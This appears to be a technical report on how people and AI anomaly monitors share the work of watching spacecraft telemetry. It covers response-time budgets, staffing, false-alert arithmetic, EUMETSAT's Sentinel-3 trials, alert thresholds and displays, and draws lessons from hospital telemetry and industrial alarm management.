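Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, divide the response to an anomaly into detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and carrying that out. If T is the time from the start of the fault until it does harm, people can handle it only if

t_detect + t_diagnose + t_decide + t_act < T

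To study these times for the International Space Station, NASA researchers followed real investigations remotely and interviewed astronauts, flight controllers and instructors. They also reconstructed detailed timelines of past anomalies and worked out how the same events would unfold on a flight to Mars, where a radio message can take about 20 minutes each way. Any team with good logs can reconstruct timelines of its own past anomalies, showing when the earliest sign appeared in the data, when somebody noticed it, and how long everything after that took.

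Suppose equipment on Columbus overheats 30 minutes after the cooling pump stops. A controller who needs 2 minutes to notice, 10 to diagnose, 5 to decide and 3 to switch pumps will finish with 10 minutes to spare. But if the controller is busy elsewhere and takes 15 minutes to notice, the total rises to 33 and the equipment overheats. To prevent this, the team could add a louder alarm or let software start the other pump. Gradual wear might leave weeks to respond, which is enough even for a monitor that runs once a day.

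In practice, the steps overlap. Wu and Vera, in *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions*, describe the December 2013 shutdown of one of the space station's two external cooling loops. Fault-detection software had apparently switched off the pump because the ammonia in the loop was getting too cold. Flight controllers traced the problem to a valve and tried several ways of moving it while they shifted heat to the other loop and powered down equipment. The response took 14 days and two spacewalks.

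Protecting the station was urgent, but finding and repairing the fault could take much longer. Designers should therefore time these jobs separately. A team can automate the first protective action and leave the diagnosis to people.

### Four stages of automation

The usual scheme for assigning the steps comes from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It separates four stages that software can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. For the cooling pump, gathering means collecting the current, water flow and recent commands, and analysis means comparing them with past data. A decision aid would recommend starting the other pump, and full automation would start it.

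Each stage can have a different amount of automation. ATHMoS automates analysis and leaves decisions to engineers, while EnMAP's automation analyses much less but can stop all commanding. Within a stage, software can suggest an action, act only after approval, act unless someone objects within a set time, or act and report afterwards.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to judge each choice first by its effects on people, including their workload, situation awareness and skill, and then by the software's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Onnasch and colleagues later found that failures do the most harm once software chooses actions. This is a good reason to decide separately whether to automate analysis and whether to automate decisions, even if a vendor sells both as one product.

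Each step that stays with people also needs someone responsible for it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that an organisation has to assign oversight explicitly and give the overseer enough understanding to see when to step in and enough control to do it. Without the ability to step in, the overseer provides only an illusion of human control. On Columbus, an engineer who spots a wrong pump change can reverse it only through STRATOS, so the design has to include a quick way to reach STRATOS.

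### One alert, three arrangements

Suppose again that the pump's current is rising but still within limits, and an AI monitor flags it. What happens next depends on the monitor's role.

In the most cautious arrangement, controllers keep their limit checks and displays, and the monitor's alerts appear alongside them. This increases workload, at least at first, because controllers get the new alerts, some of them false, on top of all their old ones. But they also have the best chance of catching what the monitor misses, as long as they keep looking at the data themselves.

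A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that condition. Let m be the share of anomalies the monitor misses, s the share of those that controllers look at anyway, and h the share they recognise when they look. The share of all anomalies that nobody catches is then

m × (1 − s × h)

If the monitor misses 10 per cent of anomalies and controllers recognise half of the missed ones they look at, 5 per cent go undetected when controllers look at all the data. If controllers look at only a fifth of the data containing those misses, 9 per cent go undetected. Half may be too high an estimate, since a fault subtle enough to escape the monitor may well escape a person. Controllers therefore protect against the monitor's misses only if they keep checking data it hasn't flagged.

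In the second arrangement, the monitor filters what people see. The pump appears on a short list instead of among dozens of expected alerts, so workload falls and the controller has time to examine it properly. But if the software labels the rise an ordinary trend, the controller may never see it. For anything the filter hides, s is close to zero, and the remaining protection comes from any limit checks the team has kept outside the filter.

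The Columbus controllers asked for a milder filter that would distinguish expected out-of-limits alerts from unexpected ones. This might need only a link to the timeline and a list of the changes each command should cause. A controller can read such a rule and see whether it is right, which is much harder to do with a model trained on a year of telemetry.

A team can also write down which alarms the filter must never hide. The University of Toledo has such a rule for its hospital monitor technicians, who act as a human filter between the alarms and the nurses. Technicians may turn off alarms for non-lethal heart rhythms at their discretion, but they may never suspend lethal alarms or turn off the alarms for certain irregular beats. Each shift, they document every alarm they adjust or turn off. A space team could let its monitor hold back expected alerts during a valve change, but never the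 alert for the hard limit on cooling-water temperature.

In the third arrangement, the monitor starts the other pump and then reports the change. This gives the controller the least work at the time, and it may be the only option when T is too short for a person to respond. However, a false alarm now causes a needless pump change, and if the real fault was in the current sensor, the controller has to find that out after the configuration has changed. Automatic action also doesn't help with faults the monitor misses, and a controller who seldom handles the pumps will be slower to notice that something is wrong.

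Automatic switching saves the controller a few minutes of work when the fault is gradual wear, but it also adds a new way for things to go wrong. After a sudden stop, it could save the equipment. The same monitor can reasonably have a different role for each fault, and the time available to respond is the best guide to choosing that role.

### How many streams one person can watch

The division of work also determines how many telemetry streams one person can handle. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where monitor watchers follow the heart rhythms of many patients, often from a room far from the wards. *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2017) cites a survey in which 47 per cent of 3,744 respondents worked in hospitals that used monitor watchers. The number of patients per watcher varies widely. A research proposal on Grantome, a database of grants, suggested that hospitals set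 this number by what the technology could handle rather than what people could.

That grant led to a randomised trial by Segall, Hobbs, Granger and colleagues (2015), *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*. They assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. All but one of the heart signals were recordings from real patients. Participants also had to document events and report them by phone, as they would at work. During the simulation, a patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

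Response times rose significantly as the number of patients increased, and participants also did worse at their other tasks. The researchers had set a goal of less than 20 seconds, which participants with 48 patients missed significantly more often than any other group.

The trial is good evidence that the number of patients affects performance, but rather weak evidence for any particular limit. Later writers often take it as evidence for a limit of 40. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, reports that responsibility for more than 40 patients significantly delays the recognition of serious rhythms. But performance was already getting worse below that number, and with only about eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between 32 and 40. It also tested four hours of work, while 68 per cent of respondents in the 2017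 survey reported 12-hour shifts for monitor watchers.

Some hospitals go above 40 anyway. At the Cleveland Clinic, according to Cardiovascular Business, each technician watched up to 48 patients, with lead technicians on site to supervise. The central unit monitored 99,048 patients in its first 13 months. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* presents the programme as a success. The programme detected 79 per cent of events at first and 84 per cent later. The clinic did not compare technicians who had 48 patients with technicians who had fewer, so nobody can tell how many of the missed events were due to the load.

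The clinic also reduced the load by requiring doctors to give a reason from a standard list before putting a patient on telemetry. Satellite operators can do something similar when they choose which parameters the AI monitor covers.

An operator's load depends on more than the number of streams. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later simulated dangerous heart rhythms in working hospital units and found that nurses responded more slowly when they felt busier, whatever their experience. They could not fully separate workload from other factors, but the result fits the flight simulations in which people neglected the gauges because they had other tasks. An engineer who can handle 1,000 parameters when little else is happening may therefore be unable to handle 200 during a manoeuvre.

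None of these numbers applies directly to spacecraft, where most parameters can go unchecked for hours. A team would have to run its own version of the trial at several loads, using its own telemetry with a fault hidden in it.

### Staffing for the worst day

AI monitors are often promoted as a way to do the same work with fewer people. Before relying on that promise, a team should work out how many people it needs when something breaks. Wu and Vera report that about 60 flight controllers run the space station on an ordinary day, but a serious anomaly can occupy up to 150 people around the clock for days or weeks. According to Buckland and colleagues, anomalies that needed urgent diagnosis by experts on the ground averaged 1.7 a year over the station's life. An average week is therefore a poor guide to how many people the station needs.

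The US Navy used automation to cut the core crew of its Littoral Combat Ships, small vessels for coastal waters, to 40. Aircraft and mission crews brought the planned total to about 88, compared with more than 200 people on the Navy's older frigates. Crew errors led to costly repairs, and investigations found that the crews had too little training and too few people. By 2016 the Navy had raised the core crew to 70.

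Wu and Vera describe a study by Nita Shattuck of the Naval Postgraduate School, who modelled the crew's workload in three versions. In the simplest, which included planned work and regular interruptions, the sailors on watch already worked 2.6 hours a day more than the Navy allowed for. The second added irregular events, and the third, the most realistic, also included very rare emergencies that took up the whole crew for 12 to 24 hours. In the third version, about 30 people went without sleep for more than 40 hours, and the crew could keep only the critical watches going.

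The numbers don't apply to a control room, because a ship's crew has to maintain the vessel as well as operate it, but a control room could easily repeat the Navy's mistake. If a monitor lets one engineer look after 1,000 parameters, the team needs a plan for when the monitor breaks down, and for when it flags 60 parameters at once because a power unit has failed. Keeping a colleague on call, as the German centre does, is one option, at least for faults that can wait an hour.

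A staffing cut is also hard to reverse, because new controllers need months of training. MITRE's *Human Factors for Space Operators* (2025) points out that discussions of commercial space safety tend to focus on the people on board and overlook ground operators, and that studies often name economic pressure as a source of risky decisions. The Navy's later review recommended measuring crews' real workload after every upgrade and keeping some spare capacity. A satellite team could follow this advice by keeping its shift plan unchanged until the monitor has been through at least one serious anomaly.

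### Whether the monitor should filter

Without filtering, the workload for operators at large operations is becoming very heavy. Kongsberg Satellite Services, a Norwegian company, runs more than 350 antennas that communicate with other companies' satellites. Wegener (2025), in *From 1 to 10 million yearly satellite connections*, reports that the company's yearly satellite contacts grew from over one million to over three million, with more than four million expected in 2025 and ten million by 2030. Until recently, operators checked each contact largely by hand.

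Four million contacts a year is about 460 an hour. Spending one minute on each would take about 67,000 hours a year, or roughly 40 full-time jobs, and spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 400. At ten million contacts, those figures rise to about 100 jobs and nearly 1,000. A big company could perhaps pay for the one-minute check, but its staff would spend their days looking at contacts that were almost all fine, and people are bad at watching for rare problems.

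Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, puts the number of satellites at about 16,000. If each satellite had 1,000 parameters and each parameter needed a minute of attention every day, checking them all would take about 33,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

Halliwell, an investor and former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, concludes that no team can watch every satellite and that AI should take over more of the work. Wegener, who works for Kongsberg, says automation already beats manual work in many cases but gives no figures. Poole, writing in an American military journal, argues that direct human control of very large constellations would need far more staff, money and infrastructure. In *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article from Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems, an expert named Cunio expects small teams to oversee much larger fleets and uses the robotics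 term "fan out" for the number of autonomous machines one person can supervise.

Several of these people have money at stake, but their arithmetic still shows that people can't look at everything. That doesn't mean a particular monitor picks the right things for them to look at.

The case against leaving detection to the monitor comes mostly from hospitals. *Overreliance on Monitoring Telemetry Systems* summarises guidance that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, based on safety reports and accidents. ECRI warns that clinicians may miss events the system failed to detect, and says that automatic detection of abnormal rhythms should not replace direct surveillance of the patient. AHRQ PSNet adds that false alarms are so common that clinicians often have to go and look at the patient to judge whether an alarm is real.

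However, extra human monitoring also has a mixed record. *Telemetry Monitor Watchers Reduce Bedside Nurses' Exposure to Alarms* cites studies from the 1990s in which adding dedicated watchers to automatic alarms made no difference to most patient outcomes. ECRI's advice also depends on having a patient to go and see. Spacecraft engineers have only the telemetry, so the closest they can come to direct surveillance is to open the plots that the monitor did not flag.

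The two sides also have different losses in mind. A failed contact with a ground station often means waiting for the next pass, while a missed ventricular fibrillation can kill someone in minutes. For most telemetry from a large satellite, the consequences of missing a problem are closer to those of a failed contact, so the case for filtering it is strong. For a few parameters, such as those of the main battery, a missed problem is closer in severity to a missed ventricular fibrillation. If a team keeps 20 of these parameters outside the filter and an engineer spends a minute a day on each, the checks take 20 minutes a day.

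## Setting how many alerts reach the operator

Once a team relies on an AI monitor to watch most parameters, it has to decide how readily the monitor should raise an alert. Accuracy is a poor guide because anomalies are so rare that a monitor can be right more than 99 per cent of the time even when nearly all its alerts are useless.

### Why an accurate monitor can give mostly false alerts

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 parameters once per orbit. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day, so the monitor produces 14,000 scores. Suppose also that one of those scores is anomalous, that the monitor flags 95 per cent of anomalous scores, and that it wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of normal ones. The average daily counts are then:

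| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous scores | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Normal scores | 42 | 13,957 | 13,999 |

The monitor classifies 99.7 per cent of the scores correctly, but of its roughly 43 alerts a day, 42 are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an engineer spends seven hours a day on the false ones.

Let b be the base rate, s the monitor's sensitivity (the share of anomalous scores it flags) and f its false-alarm rate. Then

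share of alerts that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent increases the share of alerts that are real only from 2.2 to 2.3 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles that share. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 15,000 normal scores.

A false-alert rate of 0.3 per cent is realistic. EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite organisation, tried two AI monitors on its Sentinel-3 satellites. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setting for one of them, which treats 0.3 per cent of the training data as novel. Sentinel-3 routinely reports 46,000 parameters, so with 14 scores a day for each parameter, that rate would produce more than 1,900 false alerts daily. The trial covered only a selection of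 parameters, partly because monitoring all of them would have overloaded the engineers.

### Requiring two flags in a row

A common way to cut false alerts is to alert the operator only after two flags in a row on the same parameter. If false flags were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 0.003 × 0.003, or 9 in a million. With 14,000 scores a day, that would be about one false alert every eight days instead of 42 every day.

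However, false flags are not independent. Whatever made a normal temperature look odd on one orbit, such as a change of season or an instrument warming up after a restart, is usually still there on the next. If half of all false flags are followed by another on the same parameter, the rule leaves about 21 false alerts a day, which is a useful reduction but still far more than one every eight days.

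Heart monitors can also produce too many false alarms. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* estimates that a portable monitor with a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would give about 4,700 false alarms over a day's 100,000 heartbeats. Requiring five suspicious beats in a row before an alarm would cut that by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 500. If errors were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 44 days. The more cautious estimate makes sense because walking disturbs the readings for many beats in a row.

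The rule also delays each alert by one orbit, or about 100 minutes, because it waits for a second flag. That hardly matters to an engineer who reads a weekly report, but it is far too long for a cooling failure that does damage within half an hour. A fault that shows for only one orbit never produces an alert. In the invented example, which has a single anomalous score a day, the rule would remove the only real alert along with many of the false ones.

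### EUMETSAT's measure of paranoia

The arithmetic so far sorts scores into normal and anomalous, which leaves out harmless novelties, such as a battery that runs slightly warmer after a change of schedule. Trollope and colleagues argue that a flag on one of these should not count as a false positive, although it still costs an engineer time. They propose a separate measure, paranoia, which is the probability that an expert would consider a flagged case normal:

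paranoia = (TP_novelty + FP) / (TP_novelty + TP_anomaly + FP)

TP_novelty is the number of flags on harmless novelties, TP_anomaly is the number on real anomalies, and FP is the number caused by statistical error, where the data did not differ meaningfully from the training data.

Suppose a monitor raises 50 flags in a month, of which five are anomalies, 30 are harmless novelties and 15 are statistical errors. The monitor correctly detected something new in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. But its paranoia, the share of flags that were not anomalies, is 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. A developer could truthfully report the 70 per cent figure even though engineers would find no anomaly behind most of the flags.

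Data from ESA suggest that the gap between detecting events and detecting anomalies is large in practice. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) describes the agency's public test set for AI monitors, in which experts marked 844 events from two missions, 148 of them anomalies. If a monitor flagged every marked event and nothing else, 82 per cent of its alerts would still be for events that are not anomalies.

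Paranoia is one minus the share of flags that are real anomalies, so it adds little mathematically. It is useful because it makes developers count harmless novelties against a monitor. EUMETSAT published no paranoia figures for its monitors because the trial deliberately included noisy parameters and known anomalies, and the settings changed during it. The measure also depends on the expert being right, and one of EUMETSAT's cases shows how an expert could easily be wrong.

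### The loose thermistor on Sentinel-3A

In November 2020, a thermistor (a small temperature sensor) on the outside of the Sentinel-3A satellite began to give wrong readings. EUMETSAT's engineers believe it had come loose. The satellite turns every two months to calibrate an instrument against the Moon, and each turn seems to have pulled the sensor a little further away and made its readings worse. The readings changed unmistakably on 16 May 2022, and from the start of 2023 they were meaningless.

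One of the team's monitors used the same kind of nearest-neighbour comparison as ESA's and the German centre's. When the team ran it over this history, it correctly flagged the change from November 2020, about 18 months before the change became obvious. On paper, this is an excellent result for novelty detection.

Trollope and colleagues concluded that an engineer would very probably have dismissed those early flags. The readings soon dropped back into the range of earlier years and followed the usual seasonal pattern. Satellite temperatures also tend to rise gradually as the satellite ages, so slightly high values over a winter would not have looked alarming. The engineer would probably have blamed an "overly paranoid" tool.

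They also thought a worse outcome was likely, which they compare to the boy who cried wolf. The engineer might have added that winter's readings to the training data to stop alerts about what looked like normal ageing. The monitor would then have treated similar readings later in 2021 and in early 2022 as normal, and the team would have discovered the fault in May 2022, on the same day as with traditional monitoring.

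This is the developers' own judgement about what would have happened, since no engineer received the flags in 2020, but it is easier to believe because it reflects badly on their tool. It also exposes a weakness in the paranoia measure. An expert reviewing the early flags at the time would have marked them as normal, which would have raised the monitor's paranoia score and given the team another reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

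### Removing alerts without removing faults

Trollope and colleagues conclude that engineers will act on a subtle alert only if they see very few useless ones. They tried several ways to reduce the useless alerts. Each removes a particular kind of harmless alert but can also hide a real fault that looks the same.

One cause often sets off many alerts. Sentinel-3 carries an instrument with infrared detectors that must stay below 80 kelvin. When their cooling stops, temperatures change across the whole satellite and some heaters respond. Gas escaping from the warming instrument also pushes on the satellite, which changes the speed of its reaction wheels. An engineer needs to see the alert about the cooler, which is harder to find among dozens of others. EUMETSAT's software therefore lets engineers mark some parameters as influencers and others as their followers. When the software flags an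 influencer, it stops evaluating that influencer's followers.

Suppressing alerts on followers can hide a second fault. If a heater breaks while the cooler is off, the monitor produces no alert because the heater's temperature is a follower. Faults in followers can also go unreported for months if the influencer stays flagged because its own sensor has failed. A time limit on each suppression would reduce this risk, as would keeping the ordinary limit checks active on the followers.

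Planned operations cause another large group of alerts. When controllers put Sentinel-3's ocean-colour instrument on standby, its fine temperature control switches off. The temperature stays unusual for a while after the instrument returns to normal mode, so a rule that suppressed alerts only during standby would end too early. EUMETSAT's software reads the start and end times from the team's scheduling tool, where engineers can allow for the recovery period, and ignores flags raised between them. This also helps distinguish a commanded change from a fault with the same effects, which is close to what the Columbus controllers wanted from their limit checks.

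Faults also occur during operations. The thermistor came loose a little more with each lunar calibration, so masking those calibrations would have hidden the moments when it moved. The later readings would still have been visible, but the mask would have completely hidden a fault that appeared only during the turn. A less drastic option is to widen the tolerance during an operation. Hudgins (2020), in *Operational Use of Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection*, shows a monitor from the American company General Dynamics that allows for an expected period of unpredictable reaction-wheel motion but still flags unexpected motion.

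Seasons and ageing need different treatment because they never end. One Sentinel-3 temperature varies with each orbit, the time of day, the season and the 11-year solar cycle, and rises slowly as the satellite's reflective surfaces age. In a test without a correction for ageing, the monitor flagged all 5,198 orbits. A simple correction reduced that to 461, of which 457 were in the mildest category, three in the middle and one in the most serious.

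EUMETSAT then tried a fuller model of the expected temperature at time t:

f(t) = F_ageing × t^(1/a) + F_annual × sin(2πt/λ_annual + δ_annual) + F_solar × sin(2πt/λ_solar + δ_solar) + i

The first term describes ageing, the two sine waves describe the yearly and solar cycles, and i is a constant starting value. Each F sets the size of an effect, a sets how quickly ageing levels off, each λ is the length of a cycle and each δ shifts it in time. Trained on data from 2017, the uncorrected monitor gave its most serious flag to all 1,290 orbits tested from early 2024. With the model, only one serious flag remained, which the team confirmed was real. This result is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the team appears to have fitted the curve to the whole temperature record, including the months it was tested on.

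A model like this can also hide a slow fault by fitting it as normal change. If the record had included the loose thermistor's rising readings, the fit could have attributed some of the rise to ageing. Engineers can reduce this risk by using what they know about the materials and the orbit to estimate in advance how large each effect could plausibly be, then investigating any fitted effect that is larger.

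Some flags come from differences too small to matter. In one week, the monitor flagged 43 of about 100 orbits for a regulated voltage because some readings were lower by 0.25 millivolts, the smallest step the sensor can report. The voltage was steadier than in the training data. The team found that adding a simulated week with this kind of variation to the training data would have cut the flags to four. That fix was sensible for this voltage, but a monitor that had learned to ignore steadiness everywhere would have missed the failing thermostat on XMM-Newton, which also gave unusually steady readings.

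A team can also keep all the flags but combine them. To find impacts by tiny meteoroids or debris, EUMETSAT's software checks 13 parameters of the system that points the satellite and reports an impact only when at least seven are unusual on the same orbit. It found all five impacts the team already suspected from April 2019 to June 2024, plus nine weaker candidates. This rule works because an impact affects many of these parameters at once. A similar rule would not have flagged the thermistor, which was a single sensor.

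Ranking leaves every alert on the list but puts the important ones first. *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* (Qian, DeJong and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping anomalies by cause, effect on the mission, severity and required recovery action. This helps with faults that have happened before, but a new kind of fault has no category yet, so its rank may be little better than a guess. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guide, recommends a separate set of key alarms that stay usable even when the main list is overloaded.

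Even a summary rule can hide a fault. EUMETSAT's monitor grades flags yellow, orange or red, and it brings a parameter to the engineers' attention if 30 per cent of the orbits in a report are yellow, 5 per cent are orange or a single one is red. A slow fault that turned a quarter of the orbits yellow would stay below the threshold every week. Someone should therefore check occasionally what the rules have held back. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a British guide for industrial plants, includes an example of a hazard study to carry out before suppressing alarms. The study reviews the plant's operating modes and the alarms to be suppressed in turn. A satellite team could do a similar study and ask which faults would produce alerts identical to those each rule removes.

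### Alarm limits from industrial plants

Industrial plants have had published targets for alarm rates for decades. The best known are in the EEMUA 191 guide and the American standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The current edition of the international version, IEC 62682, dates from 2022. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compares their targets, and Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives the EEMUA figure for a major upset.

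| Measure, per operator | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | About 1 |
| Alarms in ten minutes during an upset | No more than 10 | Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes |
| Alarms that stay on for a day or so | Fewer than 5 | Fewer than 10 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80, 15 and 5 per cent | 80, 15 and 5 per cent |

The IChemE comparison uses the third edition of EEMUA 191. A fourth came out in November 2024, so a team should check the numbers against it before adopting them. The current edition of ISA-18.2 is from 2016, although ISA has begun revising it.

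The target of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on an estimate of how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Many plants allow more. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives a typical target of fewer than 288 a day, and the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) lists actual daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. During one incident they received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

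A few faulty alarms often cause most of the alarm load. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, which cut the average alarm rate by 26 per cent. Before adjusting a monitor's overall threshold, it is worth looking for the few parameters that produce most of its flags.

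These targets only partly suit an AI monitor. They limit how often operators are interrupted but do little to measure whether the interruptions were worthwhile. The invented monitor's 43 alerts a day are well below the daily target of 144, even though 98 per cent of them are false. The targets also assume that an alarm calls for prompt action. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a sign of a condition "requiring a timely response", which most novelties do not need. Investigating a novelty can also take far longer than ten minutes.

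The plant targets are therefore a reasonable starting point for the limit checks at a controller's console. A daily list of novelties needs its own limit, based on how many investigations the engineers can finish. EUMETSAT keeps its monitors' flags out of the control room for now, because controllers there must respond within minutes or hours and have no time for superfluous alerts. Most of the flags go into weekly or monthly reports.

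### What hospitals put up with

Alarms are very frequent in hospitals without such limits. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The two busier departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds, or 20 in ten minutes, though each department's whole staff shared these alarms. In adult intensive care, *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80 per cent of which needed no action.

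Staff in the Swedish departments typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. When there were 48 more alarms an hour, they took about ten seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms, but less than half a second longer to confirm high-severity ones. This supports assigning priorities to alarms, as long as only a few get the highest.

Published rates of false alarms in hospitals vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that 85 to 99 per cent of alarms were clinically insignificant. *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry* (Pidoux, Conus and colleagues, 2024) counted false alarms in 53 heart-surgery patients who wore both a standard wired monitor and a wireless patch. It found that 21 of the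 wired monitor's 190 alarms (11 per cent) were false, as were 5 of the patch's 174 (3 per cent).

Pidoux and colleagues counted an alarm as false when the patient did not have the heart rhythm it reported, usually because of noise or a loose cable. They counted an alarm for a real but harmless fast heartbeat as true, while the Joint Commission's figure would include it as insignificant. The two kinds of alarm differ in the same way as a statistical error and a harmless novelty, and better sensors reduce only the errors. The Swiss nurses placed the electrodes carefully and set the alarm limits strictly, so other hospitals could expect worse results from the same equipment.

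*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, a study in two intensive care units, identifies alarm limits that do not suit the patient as the main cause of false alarms. A heart-rate alarm with limits that work for most people will sound all day for someone whose normal rate is just outside them. Using a single threshold for every spacecraft parameter causes the same problem.

### Choosing the threshold

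A monitor raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more anomalies but produces more false alerts, so the right choice depends on what each kind of error costs. If C_F is the cost of a false alert and C_M the loss from a missed anomaly, the expected cost per day is

cost = (false alerts per day × C_F) + (missed anomalies per day × C_M)

Suppose the invented monitor has three settings. It still checks 14,000 scores a day, one of which is anomalous, and each false alert takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time. The last three columns show the total hours lost per day, each assuming a different loss per missed anomaly.

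| Setting | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | False alerts a day | A miss costs 10 hours | A miss costs 100 hours | A miss costs 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 98% | 140 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 63.3 |
| Middle | 0.3% | 95% | 42 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 107.0 |
| Strict | 0.05% | 80% | 7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 401.2 |

The strict setting results in the fewest lost hours overall when each miss leads to 10 lost hours, the middle one when each miss leads to 100, and the sensitive one when each miss leads to 2,000. A threshold that suits a spare temperature sensor is therefore wrong for the main battery, even if the monitor works equally well on both.

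The calculation leaves out the harm that frequent false alerts do to people's response to real ones. Checking 140 alerts a day would also take more than 23 hours, so a single engineer could not check them all and would catch fewer than the 98 per cent of anomalies that the sensitive setting flags.

Teams can count false alerts within weeks but seldom learn of misses, which probably pushes many of them towards settings that produce fewer alerts. EUMETSAT faced this trade-off when it added a measurement to its monitor, the change in a parameter's average since the previous orbit. The monitor became much more sensitive but also flagged more harmless novelties, so the team left the feature off until it could reduce those false alerts.

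*Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry* (Lin, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice in medicine. The researchers studied a heart monitor, worn at home, that triggers an emergency notification for a pause in the heartbeat only if the pause lasts at least 10 seconds. They acknowledge that most doctors might prefer a shorter limit, but they wanted only notifications likely to lead to treatment. Of 8,404 patients, 122 had an emergency notification, and 33 of those later had a procedure such as a pacemaker implant, which is a very high yield for an alert. But the study did not examine patients without a notification, so it cannot show how many had a dangerous pause of six or eight seconds.

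Researchers who build monitors for spacecraft usually make this choice through the score they try to maximise. A common one is F0.5, which combines precision, P (the share of alerts that are real), with recall, R (the share of anomalies caught):

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The score gives more weight to precision, which *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) justifies on the grounds that needless investigations take up engineering time. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.70 on two ESA missions. Its monitor needs no labelled faults and starts giving results in its second month. The monitor sets its own thresholds using extreme value theory, the statistics of how large the rarest values are likely to be.

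A monitor that scored 0.70 would be far better than the invented one, where only 2 per cent of alerts are real, but very different monitors can get that score. One could catch every anomaly and have 65 per cent of its alerts be real, while another could catch only 55 per cent of anomalies and have 75 per cent of its alerts be real. A team responsible for a satellite that nobody can repair would much prefer the first, so it should ask for precision and recall separately.

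The team can also use more than one threshold. Suppose it applies the sensitive setting to the 20 parameters whose failure could end the mission and the strict setting to the other 980. The 20 produce about three false alerts a day and the rest about seven. An engineer needs about 100 minutes to check all ten.

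## Showing an alert so that the operator can check it

An engineer checking an alert spends much of the time looking for information, such as the telemetry plot, data from the same weeks last year, the commands sent that day, or an old anomaly report about the same unit. If the alert screen already shows these, the check is quicker and a busy engineer is more likely to do it.

### EUMETSAT's two displays

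Trollope and colleagues gave Sentinel-3's engineers two kinds of display, each for a different monitor. The first monitor was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal orbits and scores each new orbit by how badly the network reproduces it. Its display plotted this score over time next to the telemetry, with the alert threshold as a horizontal line. The second monitor compares each orbit with its nearest neighbours. Its display had three scatter plots in which each dot was one orbit. All three had the standard deviation on the vertical axis, with the minimum, the average or the maximum on the horizontal axis. Orbits from the training data were black, and new ones ranged from green to red according to how unusual they were.

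The score plot revealed slow drift well. One parameter looked normal for two weeks while its score climbed steadily until it crossed the threshold, which suggested gradual ageing. The score also saved work when nothing was wrong. Another parameter had steps and spikes that might have led an engineer to check older data or the unit's documentation, but its score stayed low throughout, so the steps and spikes were probably familiar behaviour. An engineer who skips those checks is relying on the monitor to flag any real problem, and how safe that is depends on how often the monitor has missed one.

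The score could not show why the monitor had flagged something. In the same plot, it crossed the threshold for two orbits that looked like all the others. In the scatter plots, the two new dots lay close to the black ones, so the engineers could dismiss them as statistical errors.

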